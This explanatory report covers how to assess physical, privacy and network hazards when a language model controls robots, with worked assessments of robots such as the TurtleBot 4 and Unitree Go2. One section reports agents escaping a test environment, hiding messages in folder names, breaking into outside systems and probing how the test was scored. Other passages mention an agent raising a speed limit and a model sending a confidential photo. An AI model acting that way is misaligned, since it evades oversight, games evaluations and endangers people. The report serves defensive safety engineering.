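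Clearing objects away is effective because it doesn't depend on the model. For an arm clamped to a desk, the area to clear is everything within its reach, plus anything it could knock over or pull closer with a cable or cloth. For a robot on wheels, the area is every room with an open door. Low objects matter most for a robot like the TurtleBot 4, which has no arm but can push things along the floor and snag cables. Snagging a cable could pull over a lamp or a pan of oil at the other end.

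### Work that adds up over time

Force and speed limits apply to one contact at a time, and an agent can act for hours. A machine that pushes with force $F$ at speed $v$ does work at a rate of $Fv$. Over a time $T$, its total work is therefore at most

$$W = F_{\max}\, v_{\max}\, T$$

An arm at the Class I limits of 50 N and 0.25 m/s can do work at a rate of at most 12.5 W, or 45,000 J in an hour. A real arm would do much less because it has to slow down, change direction and return for the next push.

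Most of the work a robot does is lost to friction, and it becomes dangerous mainly when something stores the energy. Lifting objects is one way to store it. An arm that can push with 50 N can raise 5 kg by 1 m in about four seconds, which stores 49 J. After ten such lifts onto a shelf, the 50 kg load holds 490 J and could fall on someone who bumps into the shelf.

A hanging load can build up energy from repeated small pushes. If an arm pushes a 100 kg load with 50 N over 10 cm, it adds 5 J. Twenty pushes timed to the swing could add up to 100 J, and the load would then pass its lowest point at about 1.4 m/s. Jacks, clamps and pumps can also build up a large force from many small movements.

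Repeated work can also release energy already stored in the surroundings. Loosening a screw takes little force and seems harmless, but loosening the last screw in a bracket may bring down a cupboard.

The notation for capacity for harm already allows for this, because it covers every sequence of commands. Let $R(w)$ be the set of all arrangements of the place that the agent could bring about, starting from its present arrangement $w$. Let $h_1(w')$ be the worst injury that one more command could cause in arrangement $w'$. Then

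$$H(w) = \max_{w' \in R(w)} h_1(w')$$

An assessor who looks only at the room as it is today calculates $h_1(w)$, which can be far lower. Gao and colleagues describe the same difficulty for the robot. Each action changes the surroundings, and a failed attempt may leave them in a state from which the original plan can't continue. An agent that has left a pan half off the stove may then try to fix it from an arrangement that nobody assessed.

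No one can list everything in $R(w)$, and a more capable model may find arrangements that the assessor didn't think of. In *Project Pilot*, for example, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 worked out the angle of a simulated drone's camera to within four degrees from the lines of grout on the floor. This is evidence only that the model can make good use of what it sees. Using a wedge or a length of string resourcefully also takes dexterity, which models controlling robots have mostly lacked so far, though an update could change that.

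Shrinking $R(w)$ is easier than listing its contents. Bolting objects down or removing them leaves the agent less to rearrange. Short sessions also help if someone restores the room after each one. At 12.5 W, a robot can do at most 3,750 J of work in five minutes, but opening a gas tap takes far less energy than that.

### Harm without force

A robot can harm people through its camera without touching them. The TurtleBot 4's camera has its own infrared light for working in the dark, and its laser scanner measures distances up to 12 m. In Sharrock and colleagues' *Butter-Bench* set-up, the software took a photograph every second while the robot was moving, so an hour of driving would produce 3,600 photographs of a home or office. The model could also send pictures to people by message, and one of the models sent a picture of a confidential document.

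A weak machine can also follow someone. The drone in *Project Pilot* was slow, but the programs that models wrote for it could recognize a person from a photograph of their face and keep them in view. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a consumer drone using this kind of software to follow someone through the rooms of a house.

A judgement about privacy can go out of date when the model improves, even if a judgement about collisions still holds. A hardware limit can also protect privacy, but it has to be a different one, such as a lens cover or a robot without a camera.

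A robot needs even less physical capability to intimidate someone, since an arm that holds a knife near a person without moving applies no force. According to King's College London, Azeem and colleagues based some of the harmful tasks in their tests on FBI reports of technology-based abuse, such as stalking people with trackers or hidden cameras. People who rely on a wheelchair or cane compare having it taken away to having a leg broken, according to the same summary. An assessor who used only the Abbreviated Injury Scale would record no injury unless the person fell, and so would miss most of the harm.

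A robot that can send messages can also act through the people who read them. If the desk arm can't reach a valve that the model wrongly concludes should be open, the model can send a technician a message asking them to open it. People may obey such a message because they assume that it comes from whoever runs the robot, or that the robot's sensors have detected something they can't see. A false fire alarm at night could send a whole household down the stairs. The assessor therefore needs to know who receives the robot's messages and whether they could check a request before acting on it.

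### The robot's computer and the network

Even a small robot contains a general-purpose computer. The TurtleBot 4, for example, has a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that can run almost any software. An agent with a terminal on that computer can try to connect to anything else on the network, and the robot's weak wheels don't affect whether it succeeds.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out of their test environment in July 2026, while the company was testing the hacking skills of several models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but it let them install software through an internal service with its own limited connection. The agents found ways to use this service to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company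 that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

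The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. The exact numbers are therefore less certain than the main events, which OpenAI also reports.

No robot was involved, and the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and reduced their safeguards, and the model behind most of the activity was for internal research only. An agent asked to tidy a desk has less reason to attack a server.

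But one of the causes is less specific to hacking. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible and tried riskier methods as they went on. Robots often face impossible tasks, such as docking with a broken charger or picking up a cup that someone has glued down.

OpenAI had also tried to fix the problem once. Its security team rebuilt the software service in early July after an outage, which wiped the agents' messages. By 8 July, the agents had started leaving messages in folder names instead. A system connected only for software updates is therefore still connected, and closing one route is weak evidence that there isn't another.

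The assessor should consider the robot's network reach separately from its force and speed, and list every device that its computer could contact, including those it has no reason to contact. If the list includes a door lock, a heating system or a larger robot, the agent may be able to do as much harm as that device allows. An agent controlling a 50 N arm on the same network as a 200 kg mobile robot can safely be judged by the arm's limits only if someone has established that the agent can't access the mobile robot.

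### A hazard checklist

The checklist below covers the desk arm in two places. The arm and its blunt gripper are the same in both.

The laboratory is a locked room where two trained adults work. The arm is clamped to a bare desk in the middle of the room and has only foam blocks to pick up. The model runs on a computer in the same room, with no outside connection. In the kitchen, the arm is clamped to the worktop beside the stove and uses the home Wi-Fi. The family includes a toddler and a frail grandmother.

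| What to check | Closed laboratory | Family kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Children and frail adults | None | A toddler and a grandmother, neither covered by the adult limits |
| People who are asleep or don't expect the robot | None while the door is locked | Visitors, and anyone who comes in for a drink at night |
| Trips and falls | Cables and dropped blocks | Cables, dropped objects and spilled water, with people carrying hot food |
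| Surfaces that could trap someone | The desk top, for a hand or a face | The worktop, the wall and cupboard doors |
| Heights | Foam blocks could fall off the desk | Jars and pans could fall on the toddler |
| Sharp or hot objects | None within reach | Knives, a jug of boiling water and the stove |
| Switches and valves | None within reach | Stove controls, a gas tap and wall sockets |
| Chemicals and medicines | None in the room | Cleaning products and the grandmother's tablets |
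| Barriers the robot could open | None within reach | The child lock on a cupboard |
| What could build up in an hour | A pile of foam, or a loosened desk clamp | Heavy objects near the edge, or a pan left heating |
| Cameras and microphones | A camera that sees only the desk and the adults' hands | A camera and microphone that record the family |
| Messages | A screen that the two adults read | Messages to the family's phones |
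| Network | No outside connection | Phones, a laptop and an electronic front-door lock |
| What happens if the robot does nothing | Nobody depends on it | Food burns, if the family expects the arm to turn off the stove |

In the laboratory, the main remaining hazard is the arm itself, so its measured speeds and forces can mostly settle whether to let a language model control it. The adults still have to keep their faces away from the desk while the arm is on, and someone has to check that the arm can't loosen its clamp.

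The boiling water alone makes premise 3 false in the kitchen, however slowly the arm moves. The family could clear the worktop and move the arm away from the stove, which would change several of the answers, but only until someone next cooks. The toddler would still be there, so assessing the arm would still require injury data for small children, which the adult limits don't provide.

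## Checking that the limits hold whatever the model commands

Premise 2 of the argument from hardware limits is that the desk arm always stays within its measured speed and force. Unless it does, those measurements can't show that the arm is safe in the closed laboratory. A limit can stop working because a part breaks, or because the agent changes the limit or finds a way around it. Safety engineers have well-developed methods for handling broken parts, but their standards offer much less protection against an agent that edits settings.

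### What it would take to remove each limit

For each limit, an assessor can check whether anything sent from a computer the model can write to could change it. If so, the assessor should ignore that limit when working out how much harm the machine could do. The table ranks six kinds of limit, starting with the hardest to remove.

| Limit | What it takes to remove it | Can the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
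| Motor size and gearing | Different parts | No |
| Fixed current limiter or mechanical stop | A screwdriver or soldering iron | No |
| Separate safety controller | Access to its configuration | Only if its configuration is within reach |
| Firmware setting | A message or a software update | Usually |
| Software wrapper | An edited file, or a program that bypasses it | Yes, if it runs on the agent's computer |
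| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing, because the model can simply fail to follow it | Yes |

Changing a robot's gears can't reduce both its speed and its force, because gears trade one for the other. If a motor turns at speed $\omega$ with torque $\tau$, a gear ratio of $N$ gives an output speed of $\omega/N$ and an output torque of $N\tau$, ignoring friction. Take a motor that delivers 0.1 N·m at 3,000 turns a minute. With a ratio of 100, it pushes with 33 N at 0.94 m/s, measured 30 cm from the joint. Doubling the ratio to 200 doubles the force to 67 N and halves the speed to 0.47 m/s. Reducing one without increasing the other requires a less powerful motor. The rated torque also isn't the maximum, because many motors can deliver several times as much for a few seconds.

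A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, so a current limiter made of fixed components caps the torque. But many motor drivers store the current limit as a number in memory, and if the laptop can change that number, the limit is a firmware setting rather than a physical one.

A mechanical stop is a solid block that keeps a joint from turning past a certain angle. It doesn't slow the arm down, but it may keep the arm away from a stove. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* gives mechanical stops as the first option for restricting a robot's joints. ISO's standard for industrial robots (2025) has separate clauses for mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based limits. The term "axis limits" in a manual could refer to any of these, so the assessor has to find out which kind of limit it is.

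A safety controller is a separate computer that monitors the robot's speed, position or force and stops the motors if a reading exceeds a set limit. It can be very reliable, but its limits are usually numbers that someone entered. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the 2025 standard covers how people enter these numbers. One measure is a checksum, a short code calculated from the settings, which changes if the settings change. It doesn't prevent changes, and it reveals them only if someone compares it with an earlier record.

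The standard also requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats and, where a threat could affect safety, to add protection such as user authentication. A password doesn't provide that protection if it is stored in a file on the agent's laptop, where the agent could read it.

The Create 3's speed limit is a setting in its firmware, the software built into the robot, and changing one parameter raises it. A setting is a much stronger limit if someone has to move a switch inside the robot's case to change it.

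A software wrapper is a program that checks the model's commands before passing them to the robot. Its location matters more than the quality of its checks. If it runs on the agent's laptop, the agent can edit it or write another program that contacts the robot directly. The same wrapper can be a real limit if it runs on a separate computer that has the only connection to the robot and that the agent can't log in to or reprogram.

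The assessor also has to consider indirect routes. The agent may be able to write to other computers on the network, and in the Hugging Face incident, agents escaped through a service meant for installing software. If the arm can reach its own reset button or key switch, the agent may not need to go through another computer.

### A coding agent on a laptop

Suppose a coding agent runs on a laptop connected by USB to the desk arm and can run any program the laptop's owner can. The model's prompt includes an instruction to move the arm gently. A wrapper on the laptop rejects movements near the edge of the desk. The arm's firmware limits its speed to 0.25 m/s, although the motors can reach 1 m/s, and a safety controller in its base stops it after a collision. A steel block keeps the base joint from turning towards the door.

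The assessor can ignore the prompt and the wrapper, and also the firmware limit if the cable carries settings as well as motion commands, as it does on many small robots. Whether the assessor can rely on the safety controller depends on how people configure it. If the manufacturer's set-up program runs on a laptop, the agent could run it too, or send the same messages. Until someone shows that this is impossible, the assessor can rely only on the motors, the gears and the steel block, and has to use a speed of 1 m/s.

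A coding agent can remove a limit without bad intentions. If the arm keeps moving more slowly than the program commands, the agent may read the documentation, find the speed setting and raise it as part of ordinary debugging.

The owner can restore some of the limits by enforcing them on a small circuit board between the laptop and the arm. The board could accept only target positions, check each one before passing it on, and limit the arm's speed to 0.25 m/s. The laptop must not be able to reprogram the board, so the owner could keep the board's program in memory that only a person with a special tool can rewrite. The arm must also have no other connection that could carry commands, such as Wi-Fi or a second USB port.

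Nagaraja and colleagues found that the ground robot they analysed had a weakness because nothing between the user's instruction and its motors independently checked whether a command made sense.

### Performance levels

A limit that relies on electronics also fails if the electronics fail. Engineers call such a limit a safety function, meaning a part of the control system whose failure would raise the risk. They give it a grade from a to e, called its performance level, based on how often it fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. The failure rates below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the last column converts them into years of non-stop operation.

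| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These are averages over many machines, and they look less reassuring for a large fleet. If a company runs 1,000 robots non-stop, a safety function at the bottom of level b will fail dangerously on one of them about every four days, and one at the bottom of level d about every six weeks.

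The 2011 edition of ISO's standard required level d for every industrial robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition keeps level d for Class II, which covers all robots above the Class I limits, but requires only level b for Class I. The lower level makes sense because a Class I arm is still light, slow and weak if a safety function fails.

The lower level, b, allows much simpler electronics. Ferraro and colleagues note that a manufacturer can reach it with a single channel and no monitoring, so one fault could disable the function without anyone noticing.

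The case for level b is much weaker when the danger comes from the surroundings. If a software-based limit is all that keeps a Class I arm away from a gas tap, the arm's weakness gives no protection when the limit fails. Ferraro and colleagues say that some uses will require level c or higher. A stop that depends on a level b function in the robot and a level c function in the gripper reaches only level b if their exact failure rates are unknown.

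Different stops on the same machine can also have different levels. According to IBF Solutions, the standard's defaults are level d for a protective stop, which a safety device triggers automatically, and level c for an emergency stop. So the emergency stop button that a supervisor relies on may be less dependable than the automatic stop. Designers can choose different levels if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

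### What the failure rates leave out

In an ordinary factory, the failure of a robot's speed limit is dangerous only if the robot also tries to go too fast before anyone finds the fault. Anyone who justifies letting a language model control the robot by pointing to its hardware limits has to assume that the model is always trying to go too fast, so the robot will do so as soon as the speed limit fails.

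An agent that keeps triggering a limit can also invalidate the calculation behind the limit's grade. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains the standard that defines these grades. In one common design, called category 2, the electronics test themselves for faults. The tests must run at least 100 times as often as the machine needs the safety function, unless each use triggers a test quick enough to prevent the danger.

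If the designers expected the robot to exceed its speed limit once a day, testing the electronics every 14 minutes would be enough. If an agent exceeds the limit every ten seconds, the electronics would need a test every tenth of a second. Ferraro and colleagues say the 2025 standard lets manufacturers reach level d with a category 2 design, so even a robot certified to that level could be tested too rarely.

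Frequent stops also wear out switches. Manufacturers rate such parts by the number of operations after which 10% of them have failed dangerously. A relay with a rating of one million operations would reach that number in about 270 years at ten stops a day, but in less than four months at one stop every ten seconds.

A restart interlock, which keeps the robot still after a stop until someone resets it, solves much of this problem. The agent can then hit the limit only once before a person has to find out why the robot stopped. The reset has to be a physical button, because an agent that can send a reset message can hit the limit again and again.

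Software faults don't fit the failure rates well either. A worn relay may fail at any time, but a programming error produces the same failure whenever the same inputs occur. An agent that tries thousands of unusual command sequences is more likely to trigger the error than a factory program that repeats one sequence for years. DGUV says the standard deals with such errors through careful planning, review and testing rather than through the failure rate.

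The standard doesn't cover much of what an agent could do on purpose. DGUV notes that the standard excludes IT security and has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Its rules for entering safety settings apply to authorized people who change them manually, not to automated changes. A level d rating for a speed limit therefore describes how rarely the monitoring fails, not how likely an agent is to change the limit from 0.25 to 1 m/s. If an agent did change it, the monitoring could enforce the wrong limit without any fault in the electronics.

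Designers can also lower the required level by one grade if they can justify a low probability for the hazardous event. DGUV says the safe default is to treat the event as certain. An assessor should keep that default when a language model controls the robot, because nobody has the evidence to justify a lower probability.

### Stopping before contact

A robot that is too strong to touch people safely may still be able to work near them if it always stops before it reaches them. ISO calls this speed and separation monitoring. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain that it relies on sensing systems outside the robot. The robot has to begin stopping while the person is still at least a certain distance away, which *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives as

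$$S = v_h\left(T + \frac{v}{a}\right) + vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot, $v$ is the robot's speed towards the person, $T$ is the time the robot takes to react, and $a$ is how quickly it slows down. $C$ is an allowance for errors in detecting the person.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop, so $a$ is 2.5 m/s². The distance has three parts:

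- The person walks for 0.5 seconds and covers 0.8 m.
- The robot covers 0.1 m before it starts to slow down.
- The robot covers another 0.2 m while it slows down.

The robot and the person need 1.1 m between them, before any allowances. The person covers most of that distance while the robot stops, so a short stopping time matters even more than the robot's own braking distance suggests. Halving the robot's speed reduces the distance needed to 0.58 m, partly because the person has less time to walk. If a child runs towards the robot at 3 m/s while it moves at full speed, they need 1.8 m.

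*Safe physical HRI* (2019) has a similar result for a robot arm with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds. The person's movement alone would cover 0.85 m before the arm stopped.

The formula also gives the highest safe speed at a known distance. With the same reaction time and braking, and no allowances, the robot can move at up to 0.41 m/s when the person is half a metre away. It must have stopped by the time the person is 16 cm away.

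Separation can't protect someone sitting at a desk with a robot arm, because they are already too close. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives 2 m/s for a person's reaching hand, which is faster than the 1.6 m/s it gives for walking. The robot arm therefore has to be safe on contact.

If a person or the model has to notice the danger, the reaction time grows and the distance grows with it. The table uses the same walking speed, robot speed and braking as the worked example. The reaction times for people are illustrative. The model's reaction time is the average for one of the agents that Li and colleagues describe, about five seconds per call.

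| What triggers the stop | Reaction time | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic sensor | 0.1 s | 1.1 m |
| Alert supervisor with a thumb on the button | 0.5 s | 2.1 m |
| Supervisor who has to look up and reach for the button | 2 s | 6.0 m |
| Language model | 5 s | 13.8 m |

Few rooms are big enough to rely on the model to stop the robot in time. Even a faster model wouldn't be suitable, because the limit has to work when the model behaves badly. A human supervisor can help when nobody is walking towards the robot, since a one-second reaction then needs only 1.2 m. This helps explain how the organizer of *Project Fetch* caught the robot dog in time. But supervisors get bored, and hours of uneventful operation probably slow their reactions.

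A robot's braking should be measured in the worst conditions. Hartmann and colleagues report that if a robot has no function that limits its stopping time or distance, the manufacturer has to supply braking data at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum speed, payload and extension. A test with an empty gripper and a folded arm could make the robot appear to brake much better than it would with a full load and an extended arm.

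### Machines that are dangerous when switched off

Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on. Cutting the power works even if the software has failed, but some machines need power to stay safe.

Drones are the clearest example of why a single stop command can't be right in every situation. If a 900 g drone loses power 10 m up, it hits the ground with about 88 J of kinetic energy, ignoring air resistance. The EU's C1 class allows a drone to transmit less than that, 80 J, to someone's head. From 1 m the drone lands with 9 J, and stopping the propellers may be best if they are close to someone's face. The usual alternative to cutting power is a controlled landing, which needs a working battery,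 motors and flight controller, so the agent must not be able to interfere with any of them. If that isn't possible, the assessor has to keep people out of the area where the drone could fall, or use a net or tether.

An arm that holds something up has a similar problem. Hartmann and colleagues say the 2025 standard requires the arm to stay in a safe position when the power fails. The standard also includes a "normal stop", for example for the end of a shift, and IBF Solutions says stopping safely can mean, for example, that the arm doesn't release its load unintentionally. DGUV says designers have to specify what the machine does when it loses energy, and suggests mechanical brakes or valves that keep a hydraulic or pneumatic cylinder from sinking.

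If the arm has trapped someone's hand against the desk, a stop that locks the joints with brakes may keep the hand trapped. Before the agent gets control, the people nearby need to know how to release the brakes.

Balancing robots fall over when they lose power. Picture a 60 kg humanoid that is 1.6 m tall and topples like a uniform pole. The fall releases about 470 J, and the top of the robot reaches the floor at

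$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.6} \approx 6.9 \text{ m/s}$$

That is nearly twice the highest speed in the crash tests with a 2,350 kg industrial robot. The result would be the same even with weak motors and a low walking speed. A bad command may also be able to make the robot fall while the power is still on. An assessment of a balancing robot therefore has to count a fall among the ways the robot can cause harm.

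ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that it describes as needing active control to stay balanced and that "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include robots with two or four legs and robots that balance on wheels. According to a 2025 notice from MTA, a British trade association, ISO is writing the standard because the existing ones for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover these robots.

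In June 2026 the document was still a committee draft on which ISO had begun consulting, so nobody could yet rely on it as a finished standard. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. The draft leaves out flying robots and covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so even the finished version will not cover a humanoid in a family home. ISO plans a second part on how to integrate the robots into a workplace.

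Until then, a simple precaution is to keep everyone farther away than the robot could reach if it fell, counting its outstretched arms and anything it is holding. A robot can also sit or kneel before it cuts the power, but this takes time and depends on software. The assessor can count on it only if a controller that the agent cannot access carries it out.

### Acceptance tests

Drawings and manuals can show that a limit should hold, but somebody may have misunderstood them, which a test can reveal. DGUV says the standard requires analysis and at least a functional test of each safety function. An assessor of a robot with a language model should run the tests from the agent's computer, using the agent's account and passwords. Nobody should be within reach of the robot during the tests, and a camera or gauge should take the measurements, because a robot with the wrong settings may also report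 the wrong speed.

The tester starts by commanding full speed from every joint or wheel, sending targets outside the permitted area, and repeating the same forbidden command for an hour. The tester should also try to raise each limit with every tool on the computer, including the manufacturer's set-up program. If the measured speed or force exceeds the figure in the assessment, the assessor has to use the measured value.

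Then the tester cuts the communication while the robot is moving at full speed. Pulling out the cable breaks the connection, while freezing the agent's program leaves it open but stops new commands, so both need testing. Some robots keep following the last command for a while. If the robot does this for half a second before stopping, the separation distance in the worked example rises from 1.1 to 2.1 m. The robot shouldn't start moving again by itself when the connection returns. Delayed and corrupted messages also need testing, and Hartmann and colleagues say the 2025 standard requires protection against both.

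Restarting can undo a limit, because it may be stored only in temporary memory and return to a factory value, which could be higher. The tester should restart the robot, the safety controller and the agent's computer separately, then together, and read the settings each time. The robot should stay still after every restart until a person starts it.

Changing the payload affects several limits, so the tester should repeat the stopping tests with the heaviest load the arm can lift. The tester should also try entering the wrong payload, because many arms estimate contact force by subtracting the force they expect from the load from the force they measure. If the agent sets the payload 2 kg too high, then when the arm pushes upward, the controller may treat about 20 N of contact force as the load's weight, and the arm can press that much harder before it stops.

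A firmware update can change any limit that software enforces. The owner should record the settings and their checksums before an update, then compare them with the new ones and repeat all the other tests afterwards. The tester should also try to install an older version from the agent's computer, since an older version may bring back a fault that the manufacturer has fixed. If the installation works, the owner can't rely on the firmware limits to hold whatever the model commands.

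Ferraro and colleagues note that manufacturers must tell integrators which tests are needed after hardware or software changes that could affect safety. A robot with an agent needs at least those tests. Automatic updates should be off, because an update could change the robot's limits without anyone testing them.

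## Four machines assessed from start to finish

A safety assessment combines the measurements, injury limits, surroundings and acceptance tests for one machine. This section assesses a small wheeled base, a robot dog, an indoor drone and a humanoid. The first two are commercial products with published specifications. Like the desk arm, the drone and the humanoid are invented examples with round numbers.

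In each case, a coding agent has direct access to the machine and can change any setting that software controls. A manufacturer's figure is therefore provisional until somebody has tested the machine with its limits unlocked. The impact forces come from the spring model of a collision, which treats the machine as rigid and so probably overstates the force from a machine that bends or has padding. The calculation also uses the effective mass, which is the robot's whole mass if it moves as a single body.

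### A small wheeled base

The TurtleBot 4 has no arm, and it drives at less than half of walking pace even with its safe mode off.

| | TurtleBot 4 |
|---|---|
| Mass | 3.9 kg |
| Top speed | 0.46 m/s |
| Energy | 0.4 J empty, 1.4 J with a full load |
| Force | Steady push of up to 39 N empty, 127 N with a full load |
| Payload | 9 kg |
| Surroundings | A flat, closed floor with no stairs and no small children |
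| Physical limits | Weight, motors and tyre grip, but not safe mode |
| What the argument supports | A collision is very unlikely to cause serious injury, but a trip still could |

The mass, speed and payload come from TurtleBot's manual, and the other figures follow from them. The steady push depends on the tyres. If their grip on the floor is no greater than the robot's weight, an empty robot can push with at most 39 N before its wheels slip. That is below the clamping limit for every part of the human body, the lowest being 65 N for the face.

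With a 9 kg load, the push can reach 127 N, which is just inside the 130 N limit for the lower leg but almost twice the limit for the face. People's faces are not normally at floor level, but someone might crawl under a desk to fix a cable.

An impact can exert more force than a steady push. If the robot hits a shin that can't move away, the spring model predicts a force of about 220 N for an empty robot and 400 N for a loaded one. The force from the loaded robot exceeds even the free-contact limit of 260 N, so the impact could hurt. A serious injury is much less likely, because the loaded robot has only 1.4 J of kinetic energy, a little over half that of the desk arm at 1 m/s.

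These figures depend on an accurate payload, and sellers don't agree on it. Generation Robots, a reseller, lists a maximum of 15 kg and a top speed of 0.306 m/s. That payload is two thirds higher than the manual's, and the speed is a third too low. With 15 kg on board, the robot could push with up to 186 N. The robot has no arm, so the agent can't load it, and the people around it control the payload. They can weigh whatever they put on it and fasten it down.

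The shape of the load matters as well as its weight. The robot can turn at 1.90 radians a second, which moves its own edge at only about 0.3 m/s. But the end of a rod sticking out 50 cm from the centre would move at 0.95 m/s, twice the robot's top driving speed. If the rod were at the height of a toddler's eyes, the energy figures would be almost irrelevant.

The verdict changes beside stairs, because a fall of one storey would give the empty robot about 97 J of energy. Generation Robots lists cliff and bump sensors among the robot's features, but the agent can turn off some of the protection they provide, so a closed door or a solid barrier is better.

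A barrier also keeps people from tripping over the robot, which no limit on the robot can do. Someone who trips over a parked TurtleBot can break a hip, so the argument's full conclusion doesn't hold on a floor where people walk. It does hold if the robot drives in a pen whose sides are high enough to notice and nobody steps inside while it is running.

This result does not hold for all wheeled bases. The Ridgeback, an indoor base, carries 100 kg at up to 1.1 m/s, according to Clearpath Robotics' *Ridgeback User Manual*. It is 31 cm high, slightly lower than the TurtleBot 4. At full speed, its load alone has about 60 J of kinetic energy, around 145 times the energy of an empty TurtleBot. The load's weight also lets the tyres push with up to 980 N more force before they slip. The Ridgeback could badly hurt a person caught between it and a wall.

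Clearpath Robotics' *Husky A300 User Manual* warns that the company's machines could cause serious injury or death "if improperly used or maintained". When an agent controls the machine, the assessor has to assume improper use.

### A robot dog

The Go2, made by the Chinese company Unitree, is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI* lists a weight of about 15 kg and a speed range of 0 to 2.5 m/s for the basic version. The Go2's top speed is hard to establish because Unitree also advertises a maximum running speed of about 5 m/s, "tested in lab".

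Weston Robot's *Go2 Robot Dog* lists speeds of 2.5 m/s for the Air, 3.5 m/s for the Pro and 3.7 m/s for the Edu, with a maximum of about 5 m/s. It gives a single weight, size and peak power for all three versions.

| | Unitree Go2 |
|---|---|
| Mass | About 15 kg |
| Top speed | 2.5 to 5 m/s, depending on the version and the test |
| Energy | 7.5 J at 1 m/s, 47 J at 2.5 m/s, 92 J at 3.5 m/s, 188 J at 5 m/s |
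| Force | About 900 N at 5 cm from a joint |
| Payload | 7 to 8 kg rated, up to about 12 kg on the Edu |
| Surroundings | A flat room that standing adults share with the robot |
| Physical limits | Weight, motor power and joint torque; the speed limit is unproven |
| What the argument supports | No access near people unless the speed limit is physical |

If three versions of the same body have different top speeds, software may account for some of the difference. An agent that controls the slowest version might then be able to raise its top speed to that of the fastest. The versions could also have different motors or electronics, in which case the lower speed would be a physical limit. The specifications fit either explanation, so the assessor has to assume a top speed of 5 m/s until the manufacturer documents what sets the limit and a test confirms it.

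Neither the robot's power nor the size of the room is likely to keep it below 3.5 m/s. At the peak power Unitree gives, about 3,000 W, the motors could supply 92 J in about 0.03 seconds. Grip limits acceleration more tightly, but if the feet grip with a force equal to the robot's weight, the robot could in principle reach 3.5 m/s in about 60 cm. A real robot would need more room, but an ordinary office may have enough.

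The Go2 stands 40 cm high, so it would normally hit an adult in the shin or knee, but it could hit a toddler, or an adult crouching to look at it, in the head. In the spring model, a 15 kg body hits a free head with about 89% of the force of an infinitely heavy body, so the crash tests with much heavier industrial robots are still a useful guide. In those tests, serious head injury was very unlikely up to 2 m/s but became more likely at higher speeds. The researchers did not test 5 m/s.

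In *Project Fetch*, a robot dog headed for a table of people at 1 m/s. At that speed, a blow to a head that is free to move is therefore very unlikely to cause a serious injury. If the head is against a wall, the spring model gives a force of about 1,060 N on the face, well above the 660 N that can break an upper jaw. The robot would have to move at about 0.6 m/s or slower to keep the force below 660 N, so nobody should sit or lie on the floor near it.

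A speed limit also doesn't stop the joints from crushing a hand or finger. Unitree gives a peak joint torque of about 45 N·m, which is 900 N at 5 cm from the axis, while the limit for clamping a hand is 140 N. Weston Robot lists 108 degrees of travel at the knee, so the gap behind it can open wide enough for a hand and then close. Anyone who lifts the robot by its legs while the agent is in control risks a crushed finger, though that injury will usually fall below grade 3.

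Jumps, such as the backflips in *Project Fetch*, are harder to deal with because a limit on walking speed may not restrict them. If a jump lifts the Go2's body by half a metre, it lands at about 3.1 m/s with 74 J of kinetic energy, even if it never walks faster than 1 m/s. The speed limit therefore has to cover every movement of the body. At 1 m/s, such a limit would keep jumps to about 5 cm.

The payload can bring hazards within reach that the robot couldn't touch without it. InDro Robotics' *Robot Specifications* describes a small arm, the D1, that weighs about 2.4 kg, reaches 67 cm with its claw and lifts 500 g. Mounted on the back of a Go2, it could reach more than a metre above the floor, high enough to touch most table tops and the face of someone sitting in a chair.

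The arm can lift half a kilogram, which is enough for a kitchen knife, and even the slowest Go2 can move ten times as fast as a robot arm was moving when it drove a knife into silicone. An assessment of the Go2 alone therefore no longer applies once somebody fits the arm, even though the arm is light and well within the robot's rated payload.

The owner could keep the robot in a pen, but the pen has to suit the exact model. Unitree says the basic Go2 can manage a drop or step of about 15 cm. It advertises the Go2-W, an 18 kg version with wheels on its legs, for stairs and obstacles of up to 70 cm.

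Unitree lists built-in 4G, so the robot may stay online even with the building's Wi-Fi off. Unitree also says that, with the user's authorization, the robot automatically connects to a cloud service and upgrades its own programs. The owner should refuse that authorization, because an update could change the speed limit.

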